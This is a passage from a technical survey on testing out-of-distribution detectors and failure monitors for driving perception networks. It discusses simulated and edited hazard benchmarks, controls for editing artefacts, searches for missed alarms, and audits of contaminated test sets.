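Work with recorded images is also moving in this direction. *A Dataset for Semantic Segmentation in the Presence of Unknowns*, by Laskar, Vojíř and colleagues, groups test data by whether it comes from the training domain, another domain or another sensor, and includes both normal and low light. Two light levels are too few to plot how performance changes with light, but they help a team tell the effect of darkness from that of a new camera.

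### Unknown objects in ordinary streets

Experiments on semantic shift change the object in the scene. *A Benchmark for Anomaly Segmentation* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2019) introduced StreetHazards, a dataset made by placing 250 different 3D models in CARLA's streets. The simulator renders each object together with the rest of the scene, so light falls on an added sheep from the same direction as on the cars. Three towns supply 5,125 training images, a fourth supplies the validation images, and two more supply 1,500 test images with anomalies.

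The best simple signal was the network's highest class probability, with lower values indicating an anomaly. It had an AUROC of 0.877, but catching 95% of the anomalous pixels also meant falsely flagging 33.7% of the ordinary ones. Many of these false alarms lay along the edges of ordinary objects, where one class meets another and the network is less sure. These results are now dated because later detectors use far larger pretrained models, as the recent results on SegmentMeIfYouCan show.

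StreetHazards scores detection per pixel, and every test image contains an anomaly. If the anomaly is a sheep, a simulator could easily render the same street without it, or with it at 10, 20 and 40 metres. Adding such variants would turn the benchmark into a controlled experiment on each object.

In *The Fishyscapes Benchmark*, Blum, Sarlin and colleagues (2019) instead pasted objects into photographs. One set has 1,000 hidden test images, in which objects such as cows, sofas and aeroplanes from a general image collection appear in Cityscapes street scenes. Another set uses new objects that a program finds on the web every three months, so that nobody can tune a detector to the old ones. A third has 275 real test images from Lost and Found, without the children and bicycles that other researchers had criticised.

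Pasting gives the team real streets and exact labels, but some of the images are unrealistic. Blum and colleagues place objects at random, with animals more often in the lower half of the image, so a cow may still appear above the rooftops. To make the task harder, they add fog to some images, but only to the original street, so a pasted cow stays clear and is easier to spot than a real one would be.

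### An unknown object in fog

Lost cargo on a real road may well lie in fog, so Schmidt and colleagues added their artificial fog to the Lost and Found images, at the same three densities, and left the labels unchanged. U3HS and P2F had to detect the obstacles pixel by pixel, while the density estimate, which used features from U3HS, had to detect that the image as a whole was foggy.

| Fog density β | U3HS, average precision | U3HS, false alarms (FPR95) | P2F, average precision | P2F, false alarms (FPR95) | Density estimate, AUROC for fog |
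|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.8% | 26.1% | 66.6% | 16.8% | – |
| 0.005 | 51.7% | 45.4% | 67.6% | 16.0% | 0.605 |
| 0.01 | 49.6% | 43.8% | 68.2% | 15.3% | 0.703 |
| 0.02 | 50.1% | 40.8% | 69.6% | 17.6% | 0.882 |

Of the two obstacle detectors, U3HS lost about six points of average precision, and its false alarms rose sharply. P2F hardly changed, though its average precision rose by three points. With only one figure per setting, that rise could be due to chance.

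Nearly all the harm to U3HS came with the lightest fog, and false alarms then declined a little as the fog thickened. This looks more like a single step than the correlation with fog intensity that Schmidt and colleagues describe. It is a problem for a vehicle that uses the density estimate to judge when it can still trust its obstacle detector, because at the lightest density the estimate was not much better than guessing, while false alarms had already risen from 26% to 45% of ordinary pixels.

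The density estimate also did worse on foggy Lost and Found than on foggy Cityscapes at every step. This may be because it was trained on Cityscapes, and the car parks and industrial streets in Lost and Found differ somewhat from its training data even without fog.

The experiment covers fairly mild conditions. At β = 0.02, an object 20 metres away keeps about two thirds of its contrast, since e^(−0.02 × 20) ≈ 0.67. The uncertainty ODD of the invented pedestrian detector extends to a visibility of 60 metres, which corresponds to a β of about 0.05. It is unknown whether P2F would remain steady in fog that dense. Combining fog with other properties, such as darkness and distance, quickly multiplies the number of scenes.

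### Hazards edited into recorded scenes

Generative image editors can now insert a hazard into a real recording. In *ExceptionDrive*, Luo, Sun and colleagues (2026) did this with nuScenes recordings. They defined 21 kinds of hazard, such as a pedestrian who emerges from behind an obstacle or a collapsed road surface. A vision-language model searched for scenes where each hazard would be plausible and wrote instructions for the editor. The editor then changed the affected area in every camera view that showed it.

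Combining 850 scenes with 21 hazards gave 17,850 possible pairs. The model classified 3,446 of them as suitable, and 3,181 edited scenes passed an automated review. People then checked a random sample of 168 of these and rejected five. At that rate, about 95 of the 3,181 would be faulty, which is tolerable when averaging results across scenes but not when drawing a conclusion about a single scene.

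Each edited scene is paired with its original, which has the same navigation command and driving history. Luo and colleagues ran seven planners, the software that chooses the vehicle's path, on both versions. In the edited scenes, the best planner's path entered the hazard region 78% of the time and the worst planner's 92%. The planners responded to the edits, shifting their paths by 1.25 to 2.20 metres on average, but the planner whose path shifted most wasn't the safest.

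Luo and colleagues did not test an OOD signal, but their pairs would work well for testing one. A team could run the signal on both versions of each scene and count how often it rises only after the edit. The team would first need to relabel the pairs, because some of the hazards, such as the pedestrian, are dangerous but familiar.

Most other generative work produces training data. *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* (2026) uses ChatGPT to suggest objects that are unusual in a street, then uses the image generator Stable Diffusion to paint them over a known object or onto free road. *Open-set Anomaly Segmentation in Complex Scenarios* also generates objects with Stable Diffusion, and blends them into the scene more naturally than copying and pasting does. A team could also use either method to build a test set, but if the detector had been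 trained on objects from the same generator, a good score might only mean that it had learned to recognise the generator's output.

### Whether the signal reacts to the hazard or to the editing

The same worry applies to every edited or simulated scene. A pasted sofa has hard edges, different sharpness and lighting from the wrong direction. Hendrycks and colleagues raised this objection to Fishyscapes, noting that techniques for detecting manipulated photographs can find such traces. An out-of-distribution signal that responds to these traces would score well in the test but might stay low in front of a real sofa.

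Fishyscapes contains the clearest evidence that this can happen. Between March and June 2019, Blum and colleagues improved how they inserted objects from the web by adding motion blur, blur that depends on the object's position in the image, and the glow of overexposed areas, and by adjusting the colours differently. The table gives the average precision before and after these changes, and the result on the real obstacles.

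| Detector | Web objects, March | Web objects, June | Real obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density of internal features | 78.9% | 41.9% | 4.3% |
| Nearest neighbours of internal features | 50.4% | 36.5% | 3.5% |
| Network with an extra "void" class | 52.9% | 56.8% | 10.3% |
| Bayesian network | 52.1% | 54.7% | 9.8% |
| Dirichlet network | 27.7% | 43.6% | 34.3% |
| Random scores | 2.6% | 2.8% | 0.3% |

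The two detectors that compare internal features performed much worse, while the other three held steady or improved. The feature-based detectors had probably been responding in part to the unnatural sharpness and colour of the March objects, since new objects that were just harder to recognise should have made all five detectors perform worse. Blum and colleagues also attribute the drop to sensitivity to visual appearance. However, the objects changed along with the editing, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of editing.

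A team that chose the detector with the best March result, 78.9%, would have got 4.3% on real obstacles. The Dirichlet network, which came last of the five in March, was by far the best on the real obstacles. These obstacles are much smaller and appear on unfamiliar kinds of street, which lowers all the scores and may also affect the order of the detectors. The detectors are seven years old, so the table is not a ranking of current methods.

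The most direct control is to insert a familiar object by the same method. Suppose a signal fires in 4% of untouched streets and in 85% of those with a pasted sofa. If it also fires in 60% of streets with a pasted car, most of the response probably comes from the pasting. If it fires in only 6% of them, the sofa itself is more likely the cause. The car has to be somewhere a car could be, or its position will be unusual too. A stricter control is to cut out a pedestrian and paste her back in the same place.

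None of StreetHazards, Fishyscapes and ExceptionDrive reports such a control. Each has a partial substitute:

- Fishyscapes has the real obstacles, which Blum and colleagues included precisely to expose methods that detect the pasting.
- StreetHazards has a companion set of real BDD100K images, in which motorcycles and trains count as anomalies because the training images contain none. Within the simulator, the same engine renders cars and sheep alike. But the sheep come from other model libraries than the simulator's own cars, and could differ in texture or detail. A car from those libraries would settle the matter.
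- ExceptionDrive has the unedited originals. These establish that a planner reacted to the edit, but not to which part of it. Its inserted pedestrians could serve as the missing control for an OOD signal, since they are familiar objects from the same editor as the unfamiliar hazards.

A second control keeps the object and varies the quality of the editing. The library behind *Source code for pytorch_ood.dataset.img.fishyscapes* offers the Fishyscapes validation images in unblended, slightly blended and well-blended versions. If the objects and their positions match across versions, a detector whose score falls from one version to the next is probably responding to the seams. The equivalent for artificial fog is to run the images through the fog program with the density set to zero, where the signal should fire exactly as often as on the originals.

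These controls are still necessary with better image editors, which leave fewer visible traces. The reviewing model in ExceptionDrive checks whether an edit looks plausible, but a perception network may pick up regularities in generated images that neither that model nor a person would detect.

Simulated images have no seams, but they look different from real ones. Zendel (2022), in *Unifying Panoptic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving*, notes that images from a game engine have few labelling errors but add rendering artefacts. Even a simulated sunny noon may be unfamiliar to a network trained on real streets, and its signal could fire at every step. Hendrycks and colleagues and Sun and colleagues avoid this by training as well as testing the network in the simulator. The scores therefore apply to a network that will never drive a car. They can help a team choose between types of signal,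 but the team needs recordings from the vehicle's own camera to find the visibility at which its signal starts to fire. These could show, for instance, a dummy on the same closed road on mornings with different fog.

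## Automated search for missed alarms

Controlled experiments change one property at a time, but a dangerous scene may combine dusk, drizzle and a pedestrian half hidden by a van. Five properties with ten steps each already give 100,000 scenes. A search algorithm simulates only a small part of them and uses the results so far to choose the next scene. The team has to supply four things:

1. **A scenario with adjustable parameters.** For the hypothetical pedestrian detector, these could be visibility, light, the pedestrian's distance and how much of her the van hides, each with a permitted range.
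2. **An objective.** This is a number that the program calculates from each simulated run and tries to make as large as possible.
3. **A search method.** An evolutionary algorithm starts with random scenarios, keeps those with the highest values, alters them slightly and runs them again. Other groups use reinforcement learning or tree search.
4. **A stopping rule.** The search ends after a fixed number of hours or rounds, or when the results stop improving.

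### Perception errors and missed alarms

The objective of a search determines what it finds. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) describes most test generators for automated driving as designed to maximise the number of failures. *MoDitector* (2025) directs the search at one module of the driving software, such as perception. Neither objective depends on whether an alarm accompanied the failure.

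Let e(x) be the share of frames in scenario x on which the network overlooks the pedestrian. Let s(x) be the highest value that the OOD signal reaches while the car still has time to brake, and τ the alarm threshold. A search for perception errors maximises e(x). A search for missed alarms has a condition as well:

maximise e(x) subject to s(x) ≤ τ.

If every scenario found so far raises an alarm, this condition gives the algorithm no hint about where to go next. A penalty is easier to work with:

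J(x) = e(x) − λ · max(0, s(x) − τ),

where λ sets how heavily an alarm counts against a scenario. The table uses invented results with τ = 0.5 and λ = 2.

| Scenario | Error e | Signal s | Objective J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thick fog | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.15 |
| Low sun | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Pedestrian half hidden by a van | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Zebra crossing at noon | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.00 |

The first search would return the fog, where the alarm works. The second would return the van and keep the low sun as a promising starting point, since a small change might lower the signal below the threshold.

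An uncertainty-guided search that maximises s(x) itself is useful for collecting training data, but it moves away from missed alarms because they have low s(x). A fleet that uploads only flagged scenes also leaves them out.

### Injected weather and warning time

Before running such a search, the team has to decide how early an alarm must come. Stocco, Weiss and colleagues (2019) set such a requirement in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* when they tested SelfOracle, a monitor for networks that steer a car along a lane. They ran three networks on three simulated tracks, in sunshine like that in the training images and under seven injected conditions: a day-night cycle, rain, snow, fog, and the cycle combined with each kind of weather.

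SelfOracle uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and reconstructs it. Because the network learns only from ordinary driving, it should reconstruct unfamiliar images poorly, so SelfOracle raises an alarm when the reconstruction error exceeds a threshold. Stocco and colleagues fitted a probability distribution to the errors from ordinary driving and set the threshold for a chosen false-alarm rate. They counted an alarm as correct only if it fell in a window of about three seconds that ended more than four seconds before the car crashed or left the road.

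The table gives results for the best-known variant of the autoencoder and for the researchers' own version of DeepRoad, an earlier method that compares an image's features with those of training images.

| Signal and chosen false-alarm rate | Missed alarms | False alarms, injected conditions | False alarms, ordinary driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| SelfOracle, 5% | 23.0% | 11.9% | 4.6% |
| SelfOracle, 1% | 44.1% | 5.2% | 0.2% |
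| DeepRoad, 5% | 67.3% | 9.7% | 5.4% |

The paper's introduction reports a 77% detection rate for SelfOracle with a false-alarm rate of 1%, but the detailed results don't support that combination. At the stricter setting, SelfOracle missed almost half of the failures.

Stocco and colleagues count an alarm in fog as false if the car stays on the road, though a team that wants alarms for unfamiliar input would count it as correct.

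They also report that SelfOracle can warn up to six seconds before a failure, but caution that the injected conditions strengthened gradually, so the images were already unusual well before the failure. A sudden hazard, such as a child stepping out from behind a van, would not provide such early signs.

*Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024) compares SelfOracle with signals from inside the steering network on 265 failures. One signal is the disagreement among networks in a deep ensemble. Another, Monte Carlo dropout, comes from running one network repeatedly with randomly chosen neurons switched off. A third, ThirdEye, uses maps of the image areas the network responds to. The test covered extreme and moderate weather, as well as faulty networks that sometimes left the road in sunshine.

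Each cell gives the share of failures detected, followed by the share of alarms that were correct. Both are averages over warnings one, two and three seconds before the failure.

| Signal | Extreme weather | Moderate weather | Faulty networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 5 | 100% / 42% | 89% / 91% | 92% / 100% |
| Ensemble of 50 | 100% / 100% | 90% / 91% | 93% / 98% |
| Dropout, 32 runs | 96% / 22% | 83% / 26% | 95% / 63% |
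| SelfOracle | 95% / 72% | 84% / 44% | 57% / 65% |
| ThirdEye | 94% / 19% | 75% / 12% | 95% / 43% |

SelfOracle's weakness on the faulty networks is understandable, because it checks the images and the images were ordinary. It still detected 57% of these failures, perhaps because a car's camera captures the lane from an unusual angle when the car drifts off the road.

According to the abstract, ensembles detect most failures "without any false alarms". In extreme weather, this was true of the 50-network ensemble, but more than half of the five-network ensemble's alarms were false. In moderate weather, the five-network ensemble detected every failure one second ahead but only 70% three seconds ahead. Grewal and colleagues cite three seconds as enough time to avoid a failure at the simulated speed of 30 mph.

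The comparison also favours the new signals somewhat. Grewal and colleagues tried 63 dropout configurations and 30 ensembles and reported the best three of each, while SelfOracle and ThirdEye had one configuration each. They chose the best configurations and thresholds on the evaluation data, so scores would probably be lower on a new set of failures.

### Searching with the monitor's own errors

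In both studies, people chose the conditions in advance and did not search for scenes where a particular signal would fail. *EvoEye* (Cheng, Briand and Xie, 2026) does run such a search, but it tests a collision predictor rather than an OOD signal. The predictor uses the messages between the modules of Apollo, Baidu's driving software, to estimate the risk of a collision within three seconds.

For a scenario with n frames, the objective is the monitor's average error,

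f(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ |ŷᵢ − yᵢ|,

where ŷᵢ is the predicted risk on frame i, and yᵢ is 1 if a collision follows within three seconds and 0 otherwise. The algorithm picks an earlier scenario at random and looks at the errors in similar ones. If these errors are large or vary widely, it usually tries another scenario nearby. Otherwise it tends to sample from the whole range. After every 20 scenarios it retrains the monitor and recalculates all the errors, and after six hours it stops.

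Cheng and colleagues compared this with random sampling and with AVFuzzer, a search for dangerous driving situations, running each method for six hours. They tested the retrained monitors on frames from separate drives where the original monitor had missed an approaching collision. The table gives the share of these frames that each retrained monitor detected, with the threshold set for a false-alarm rate of 5%.

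| Source of the new training scenarios | Highway with vehicles cutting in | Junction without protected turns |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 13.5% | 38.8% |
| Search for dangerous situations | 12.9% | 30.2% |
| Search for monitor errors | 31.2% | 47.9% |

The search for dangerous situations did no better than chance, probably because it kept returning to collisions that the monitor could already predict. This is good evidence for giving missed alarms their own search objective, but it is indirect, because Cheng and colleagues measured how much the monitor improved and didn't count the missed alarms each search found. They also tested only two kinds of traffic situation.

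Their objective mixes missed and false alarms. Suppose a drive has 400 frames, and the monitor gives zero risk on all 60 frames before a collision but is right on the rest. Its average error is 60/400 = 0.15. A harmless drive with a predicted risk of 0.15 throughout has the same average error, even though no alarm sounds. A team interested only in missed alarms could instead average the error over just the frames before collisions.

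Cheng and colleagues also tested an autoencoder inspired by SelfOracle, which is closer to an OOD signal. With the threshold set for a target false-alarm rate of 5%, it detected only 11% of the dangerous frames on the highway and 23% at the junction. Retraining it with scenarios from the search hardly helped, perhaps because it learns only from drives without collisions.

The same experiment illustrates why a search can't measure how common a weakness is. Even with random sampling, 137 of the 177 junction scenarios in the training data ended in a collision, because the researchers chose ranges of speeds and starting times that produce conflicts. That proportion therefore doesn't estimate how often Apollo would crash at real junctions, and an algorithm that searches for failures distorts the proportions further.

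A search that finds no missed alarms also proves little. Six hours of random sampling produced 107 highway scenarios, each with 20 parameters. Testing every combination of just two values per parameter would take over a million runs, or almost seven years at that pace. Even then, the search could not find a weakness involving something its parameters don't describe, such as the carnival procession.

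### Pairs on opposite sides of a boundary

A search for the largest error tends to end far outside the domain, where the right answer is obvious. *Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing* (Riccio and Tonella, 2020) introduces DeepJanus, which instead looks for the boundary by producing pairs of similar inputs. The system behaves correctly on one input in each pair and fails on the other. Together, these pairs form the frontier of behaviours.

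They tried it on a lane-keeping network in a driving simulator. The search starts with a road on which the car stays in its lane, copies it, and shifts one of the points that define the copy's shape. For each road m, it then calculates

eval(m) = min(w/2 − d),

where w is the width of the lane and d is the car's distance from its centre. The minimum is taken over the whole drive, so a negative value means that the car left the lane.

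DeepJanus moves a pair towards the boundary by minimising eval(m₁) · eval(m₂), replacing any product that is not positive with −1. If the car keeps margins of 0.5 and 0.4 metres on the two roads, the value is 0.20. With margins of 0.1 and 0.1 metres, it is 0.01, so the pair is closer to the boundary. With margins of 0.1 and −0.2 metres, the car fails on only one road and the value is −1.

The second objective keeps the two roads similar and the pairs different from one another. DeepJanus maximises

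spars(x, A) − k · dist(m₁, m₂),

where dist measures the difference between the two roads, spars is the distance from pair x to the nearest pair in the archive A of earlier finds, and k is a weight. Without the first term, the search tended to get stuck in one small part of the frontier. It stops after a fixed number of rounds, 100 for the roads.

Sicking and colleagues want tests of uncertainty to concentrate on transitions to unfamiliar or safety-critical scenarios, and frontier pairs supply these automatically. Each pair also comes with its own control, because weather, road surface and camera are the same on both roads. Riccio and Tonella didn't test an OOD signal, but a team could run one on their pairs and read the results as follows:

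| Signal where the car stays in lane | Signal where it leaves the lane | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Low | High | The alarm starts at the right point |
| Low | Low | Missed alarm |
| High | High | The alarm starts before the failure |
| High | Low | The signal changes in the wrong direction |

Requiring the first result for every pair would be unreasonable, because the two roads are nearly identical and a signal that changes smoothly will give them nearly identical scores. For a safety function, the team may want a high signal on both roads, as long as it doesn't start much too early. The team can check this by changing the original road into the failing one in small steps and plotting a firing curve.

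A frontier pair, like the label for a new city, applies to only one version of the network, so the team has to repeat the search after retraining.

### Scenes that no road would produce

A search algorithm that scores scenes by the failures they cause will produce unrealistic scenes if its parameters allow them. Riccio and Tonella measured how often this happened, using two networks of different quality for each task.

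People looked at 90 misclassified images of handwritten digits from each network's frontier and named the digit they saw. They named the intended digit in 69 of the better network's images (77%) and 82 of the worse one's (91%). Only one person judged each image, so the figures don't measure how much people would disagree.

Riccio and Tonella assessed the roads with an American design guideline instead of human judges. At the simulated speed of 15 mph, it requires curves with a radius of at least 47 feet, about 14 metres. Only one of the 142 roads on which the better network failed met this limit, compared with 56 of the 229 on which the worse network failed. The better network thus failed almost only on roads that the guideline would forbid, which is a good result for the network but leaves only one usable borderline pair.

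The guideline is only a rough test of which roads exist. A ramp in an old car park may well have a tighter curve than the guideline allows, and a vehicle designed for car parks has to cope with it. A road with gentle curves can also be unrealistic in other ways.

DeepJanus already restricts the inputs it generates. It changes the shape of a road or a pen stroke instead of individual pixels, which avoids images that look like noise. It also rejects roads that cross themselves or leave a fixed area, and it keeps each failing input close to one that the system can handle. These restrictions evidently still allowed some impermissible roads. A team could add the curvature limit to keep the search on permissible ones.

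Scenes generated without a search can be more plausible. In the check by Luo and colleagues described earlier, people rejected only five of 168 edited street scenes. But the rejection rate may not be as low for scenes found by a search, because their editor was designed to produce plausible hazards, whereas a search is designed to find failures.

A filter for an OOD test also has to let strange scenes through. A program that discards everything far from the training data would remove the giraffe costume along with the impossible roads, and it might work much like the signal under test. It is safer to ask people whether a scene could occur within the uncertainty ODD, however unusual it looks. They only need to review the scenes the search returns as missed alarms, far fewer than it simulates.

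## Audits of labels and metrics in existing test sets

Published test sets need to be checked by people, just as the scenes returned by a search do. A wrong label makes a correct response count as an error, and a badly chosen metric can leave out the objects the test is meant to cover. Researchers have looked for both problems, but mostly in collections of ordinary photographs rather than street scenes.

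### Known objects in "unknown" photographs

The audit closest to driving concerns a benchmark for object detectors that Du and colleagues published in 2022 with VOS, a method that trains detectors on artificial outliers. The benchmark tests detectors trained on either BDD100K or Pascal VOC, a collection of everyday photographs with 20 classes. The test photographs come from two other general collections, COCO and OpenImages.

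Du and colleagues assumed that none of these photographs contains a known class. If so, every box the detector draws on them is wrong and should have a high OOD signal. On test images from the detector's own dataset, every box counts as right. The test is easy to run because nobody has to compare individual boxes with the correct answers.

In *FindMeIfYouCan*, Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025) inspected the photographs and found that the assumption was false. People or parts of people appear in 106 of them, dining tables in 142, and other known objects in four. "Dining table" is a Pascal VOC class, but in several photographs the labels named only the spoons, glasses and food, so a search of the labels for tables would have missed those photographs.

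If a detector correctly finds a person in one of these photographs and the signal stays low, the benchmark counts this as a missed alarm. For a driving detector, only the photographs with people matter. *Unknown-Aware Object Detection* (2022), for example, lists eight known classes for a detector trained on BDD100K, all of them road users or vehicles. Even if all 106 photographs with people belonged to the BDD100K half of the benchmark, they would make up about 3% of it, so the contamination probably distorted the driving scores only slightly.

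### Objects without a box

A more serious problem is that the signal applies only to boxes the detector keeps. A detector proposes around a thousand boxes per image and discards those below a confidence threshold, which developers usually tune on known objects. If it discards every box, AUROC and FPR95 exclude the image.

Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector, drew no boxes on 59% of the OpenImages photographs and 45% of the COCO photographs when trained on the driving dataset BDD100K. When trained on Pascal VOC, it drew none on 27% and 36%, respectively. The published OpenImages scores for the BDD100K-trained detector therefore cover only about 41% of the photographs.

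Suppose two detectors are each tested on 100 photographs, with one unknown object in each photograph. The first draws a box around 90 of the objects and flags 80 of those as unknown. The second draws a box around only ten and flags all ten. The second detector can have the better AUROC, although it flags 70 fewer unknown objects. If a vehicle's only camera network misses an object, the vehicle may treat that part of the road as free.

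Montoya and colleagues added metrics from open-set detection, a field in which the detector has to locate unknown objects as well as known ones. These metrics use the labelled position of each unknown object, and there are three possible outcomes:

- A box matches the object and the signal flags it as unknown. The share of objects with this outcome is the unknown recall.
- A box matches the object, but the system accepts it as a known class. The share is the normalised open-set error.
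- No box matches the object, so the system ignores it.

A predicted box matches a labelled object if their intersection over union is at least 0.5. If a box covered only a camel's head, the camel would therefore count as missed.

### Near, far and farther objects

Montoya and colleagues also sorted the photographs by how closely the unknown objects resemble known classes. For the detectors trained on Pascal VOC, a zebra is "near" because it resembles a horse, and a laptop because it resembles a television. Objects without such a counterpart are "far". The team removed the contaminated photographs, added new ones and checked the result by hand. The final sets contain 2,082 near and 2,117 far photographs.

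For BDD100K, Montoya and colleagues removed only photographs with people. The remaining 3,568 form the "farther" group, because they resemble BDD100K's street scenes even less than the other photographs resemble Pascal VOC. They measured resemblance with CLIP, a network that represents images and text in a common space.

The table gives results on the COCO photographs for two detectors, each with one OOD signal. GEN calculates a score from the class probabilities, and DDU estimates how common a box's internal features were in training. The thresholds accept 95% of the boxes on familiar images. The last column shows the remainder after the other two outcomes.

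| Detector and signal | Photographs | AUROC | Flagged as unknown | Mistaken for a known class | Ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, GEN | near | 0.874 | 26.1% | 14.3% | 59.6% |
| Faster R-CNN, GEN | far | 0.845 | 11.0% | 8.7% | 80.3% |
| Faster R-CNN, GEN | farther | 0.788 | 3.0% | 2.0% | 95.0% |
| RT-DETR, DDU | near | 0.964 | 22.5% | 1.2% | 76.3% |
| RT-DETR, DDU | far | 0.867 | 6.4% | 1.0% | 92.6% |
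| RT-DETR, DDU | farther | 0.991 | 24.7% | 0.6% | 74.7% |

The driving version of RT-DETR has an almost perfect AUROC of 0.991 but misses three quarters of the unknown objects. On the OpenImages photographs, its AUROC is 0.996, but it flags only 14.9% of the objects. The out-of-distribution signal rejects nearly every wrong box, but it can't flag objects for which the detector never drew a box.

Montoya and colleagues conclude that near objects are easier to locate but more often mistaken for known ones. The comparison supports this because it used the same detector, Faster R-CNN, on near and far objects. The detector located 40% of the near objects and 20% of the far ones, and it misclassified a larger share of all near objects as known classes.

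Much of that second difference comes from the first, because a system can only mistake an object that it has located. Of the objects it located, Faster R-CNN mistook 35% of the near ones and 44% of the far ones. On the OpenImages photographs, the rate was higher for near objects, at 48% compared with 44% for far ones. The table therefore gives little reason to think that a near object is more likely to be mistaken once the detector has located it.

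The conclusion about farther objects is weaker still. On average across the detectors, most kinds of signal found about 14% of the near objects but only 3 to 9% of the farther ones. However, the results for farther objects come from detectors trained on a different dataset with different classes, so distance isn't the only thing that changed. RT-DETR flagged slightly more of the farther COCO objects than of the near ones.

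The open-set metrics also have a weakness, because they depend on complete labels and both photo collections contain unlabelled objects. If the signal flags an unlabelled suitcase, it counts as a false alarm. This may partly explain why only 12.6% of the boxes that RT-DETR flagged on the farther OpenImages photographs matched a labelled unknown object. Montoya and colleagues recommend reporting both the old and the open-set metrics. Across all their experiments, the old metrics correlated moderately with most of the open-set ones (between 0.56 and 0.70 in absolute value), so a good AUROC is some evidence that a system finds unknown objects.

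For driving, the larger gap is that BDD100K has no near group. The benchmark tests whether a street detector reacts to animals and household objects in ordinary photographs, but not whether it reacts to things that resemble known classes and appear on roads, such as a rickshaw, a horse-drawn carriage or a person on a mobility scooter.

The rule against known classes makes such a group hard to build, because rickshaws have drivers and an ordinary street photograph nearly always contains a car or a pedestrian. A benchmark that scores each labelled object separately could drop the rule, since it doesn't need to assume that every box in a photograph is wrong. But someone would then have to label every object in those street scenes.

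### Contaminated sets in image classification

Audits of image classifiers have found the same kind of error on a larger scale. *ICONIC-444* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) describes two ways known classes had entered the images meant to be unfamiliar that are used with ImageNet, the standard collection with 1,000 classes. In categorical contamination, a supposedly new class overlaps a known one, as "hayfield" does with "hay". In incidental contamination, a known object appears in the picture by chance, such as an aeroplane in a photograph of the sky.

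In 2023, Bitterwolf and colleagues found that more than half of the images they examined in some older out-of-distribution test sets contained known classes. They assembled a cleaner set called NINCO, with 5,879 images in 64 classes. Known objects are even more likely to appear incidentally in a street dataset, because its images show dozens of objects at once.

*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) builds a new test from labelling errors in ImageNet. An earlier project had rechecked ImageNet's 50,000 validation images and could not assign 2,597 of them to any of the 1,000 classes. Rozumnyi and colleagues examined these images using image searches and descriptions from a language model, and kept 655 that clearly show something outside those classes. One shows a Denison barb, a freshwater fish, which the original annotators had labelled "electric ray".

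These images are difficult because they were once mistaken for familiar ones. They also come from the same source as the familiar images, so a detector can't use photographic style to tell them apart. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, every combination of network and detector missed at least 51% of the unfamiliar ones. The best results on this set were 3.8 times as bad as on NINCO.

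A harder test isn't necessarily a better one for driving. More than half of the 655 images show a close relative of the class in the original label, such as another breed or a species of the same genus. A car doesn't need to raise an alarm just because it can't identify a dog's breed. *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space* (2024) criticizes some benchmarks as trivial and others for including cases that are practically undetectable. A driving team could avoid both extremes by choosing objects that are closely related to known classes but require the car to act differently.

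Mistakes can also occur when a team prepares the detector. Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, reports an AUROC of 0.326 on a collection of scanned documents, well below the 0.5 expected from guessing. The test labeled memos as unfamiliar, but both the network and the detector had been trained on memos. The detector measured distance from its training data, so it correctly scored the memos as familiar. After Balachandran removed the memos from the training data and retrained the network, the AUROC rose to 0.911.

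He derived a test for such leaks that doesn't require retraining the network. A simple classifier is given the labels and tries to separate the supposedly unfamiliar class from the familiar ones. If it succeeds almost perfectly while every detector that works without labels does badly (an AUROC below 0.65), a trained class has probably leaked into the test set. For the memos, the classifier reached 1.000 and the best detector 0.634. For a class that was difficult but actually new, the detectors were again close to guessing, but the classifier reached only 0.882.

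In a trial with known answers, the test detected 18 of 20 deliberate leaks and wrongly flagged one of 32 clean cases. These cases share only four networks, so they are not independent. The test also flagged one of 24 standard pairs of datasets, a pair that Balachandran considers difficult but not leaked. The work is a single-author preprint and doesn't include driving data.

A driving team could still treat a low AUROC as a warning, but it would then have to search the training data for the class in question. A low AUROC alone proves little, since the averaged uncertainty of U3HS also did worse than guessing on streets its network had never seen.

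### One detector under three labels

After removing contaminated images, test-set designers still have to decide whether the label should mark unfamiliar input, an exit from the ODD or a wrong prediction. These three labels often differ for the same image. Dario and colleagues found that only 64% of the training images for their runway detector were inside the ODD. The other 36% would have been familiar to the network despite being outside its permitted conditions, so the team removed them before training.

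The results in the heaviest artificial fog show how much the choice matters. The monitor that compares brightness and similar properties with the training images raised an alarm on 94.7% of the foggy images. As an invented example, a team might tolerate at most 10% missed alarms and 20% false alarms.

| When the signal should fire | Foggy images affected | Missed alarms | False alarms | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
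| The image is unlike the training data | all | 5.3% | – | pass |
| The scene is outside the ODD, which excludes fog | all | 5.3% | – | pass |
| The network's prediction is wrong | 29.3% | 4.1% | 94.2% | fail |

The dashes mean that no foggy image could produce a false alarm, because an alarm was the correct response to every one. A complete test would also include clear images, and the monitor raised an alarm on 19.1% of those.

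Guérin and colleagues argue for labelling test images by whether the network's prediction is wrong. They say that only the training images are unambiguously familiar, so defining any other set as familiar requires a subjective choice. Asking people doesn't remove the problem, because the images people find strange are not necessarily the ones a network gets wrong. Errors are easy to count on labelled data, and the monitor's purpose is to stop them.

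They also tested whether the choice of criterion changes which monitor looks best. They compared six monitors in 54 combinations of network and unfamiliar data, once by how well each monitor recognised the unfamiliar images and once by how well it caught wrong predictions. The rankings differed. Outside-the-Box clearly caught the largest share of the errors, but this didn't show in the comparison by unfamiliarity. A team that chose its monitor from an ordinary OOD benchmark could therefore miss the one that catches the most errors.

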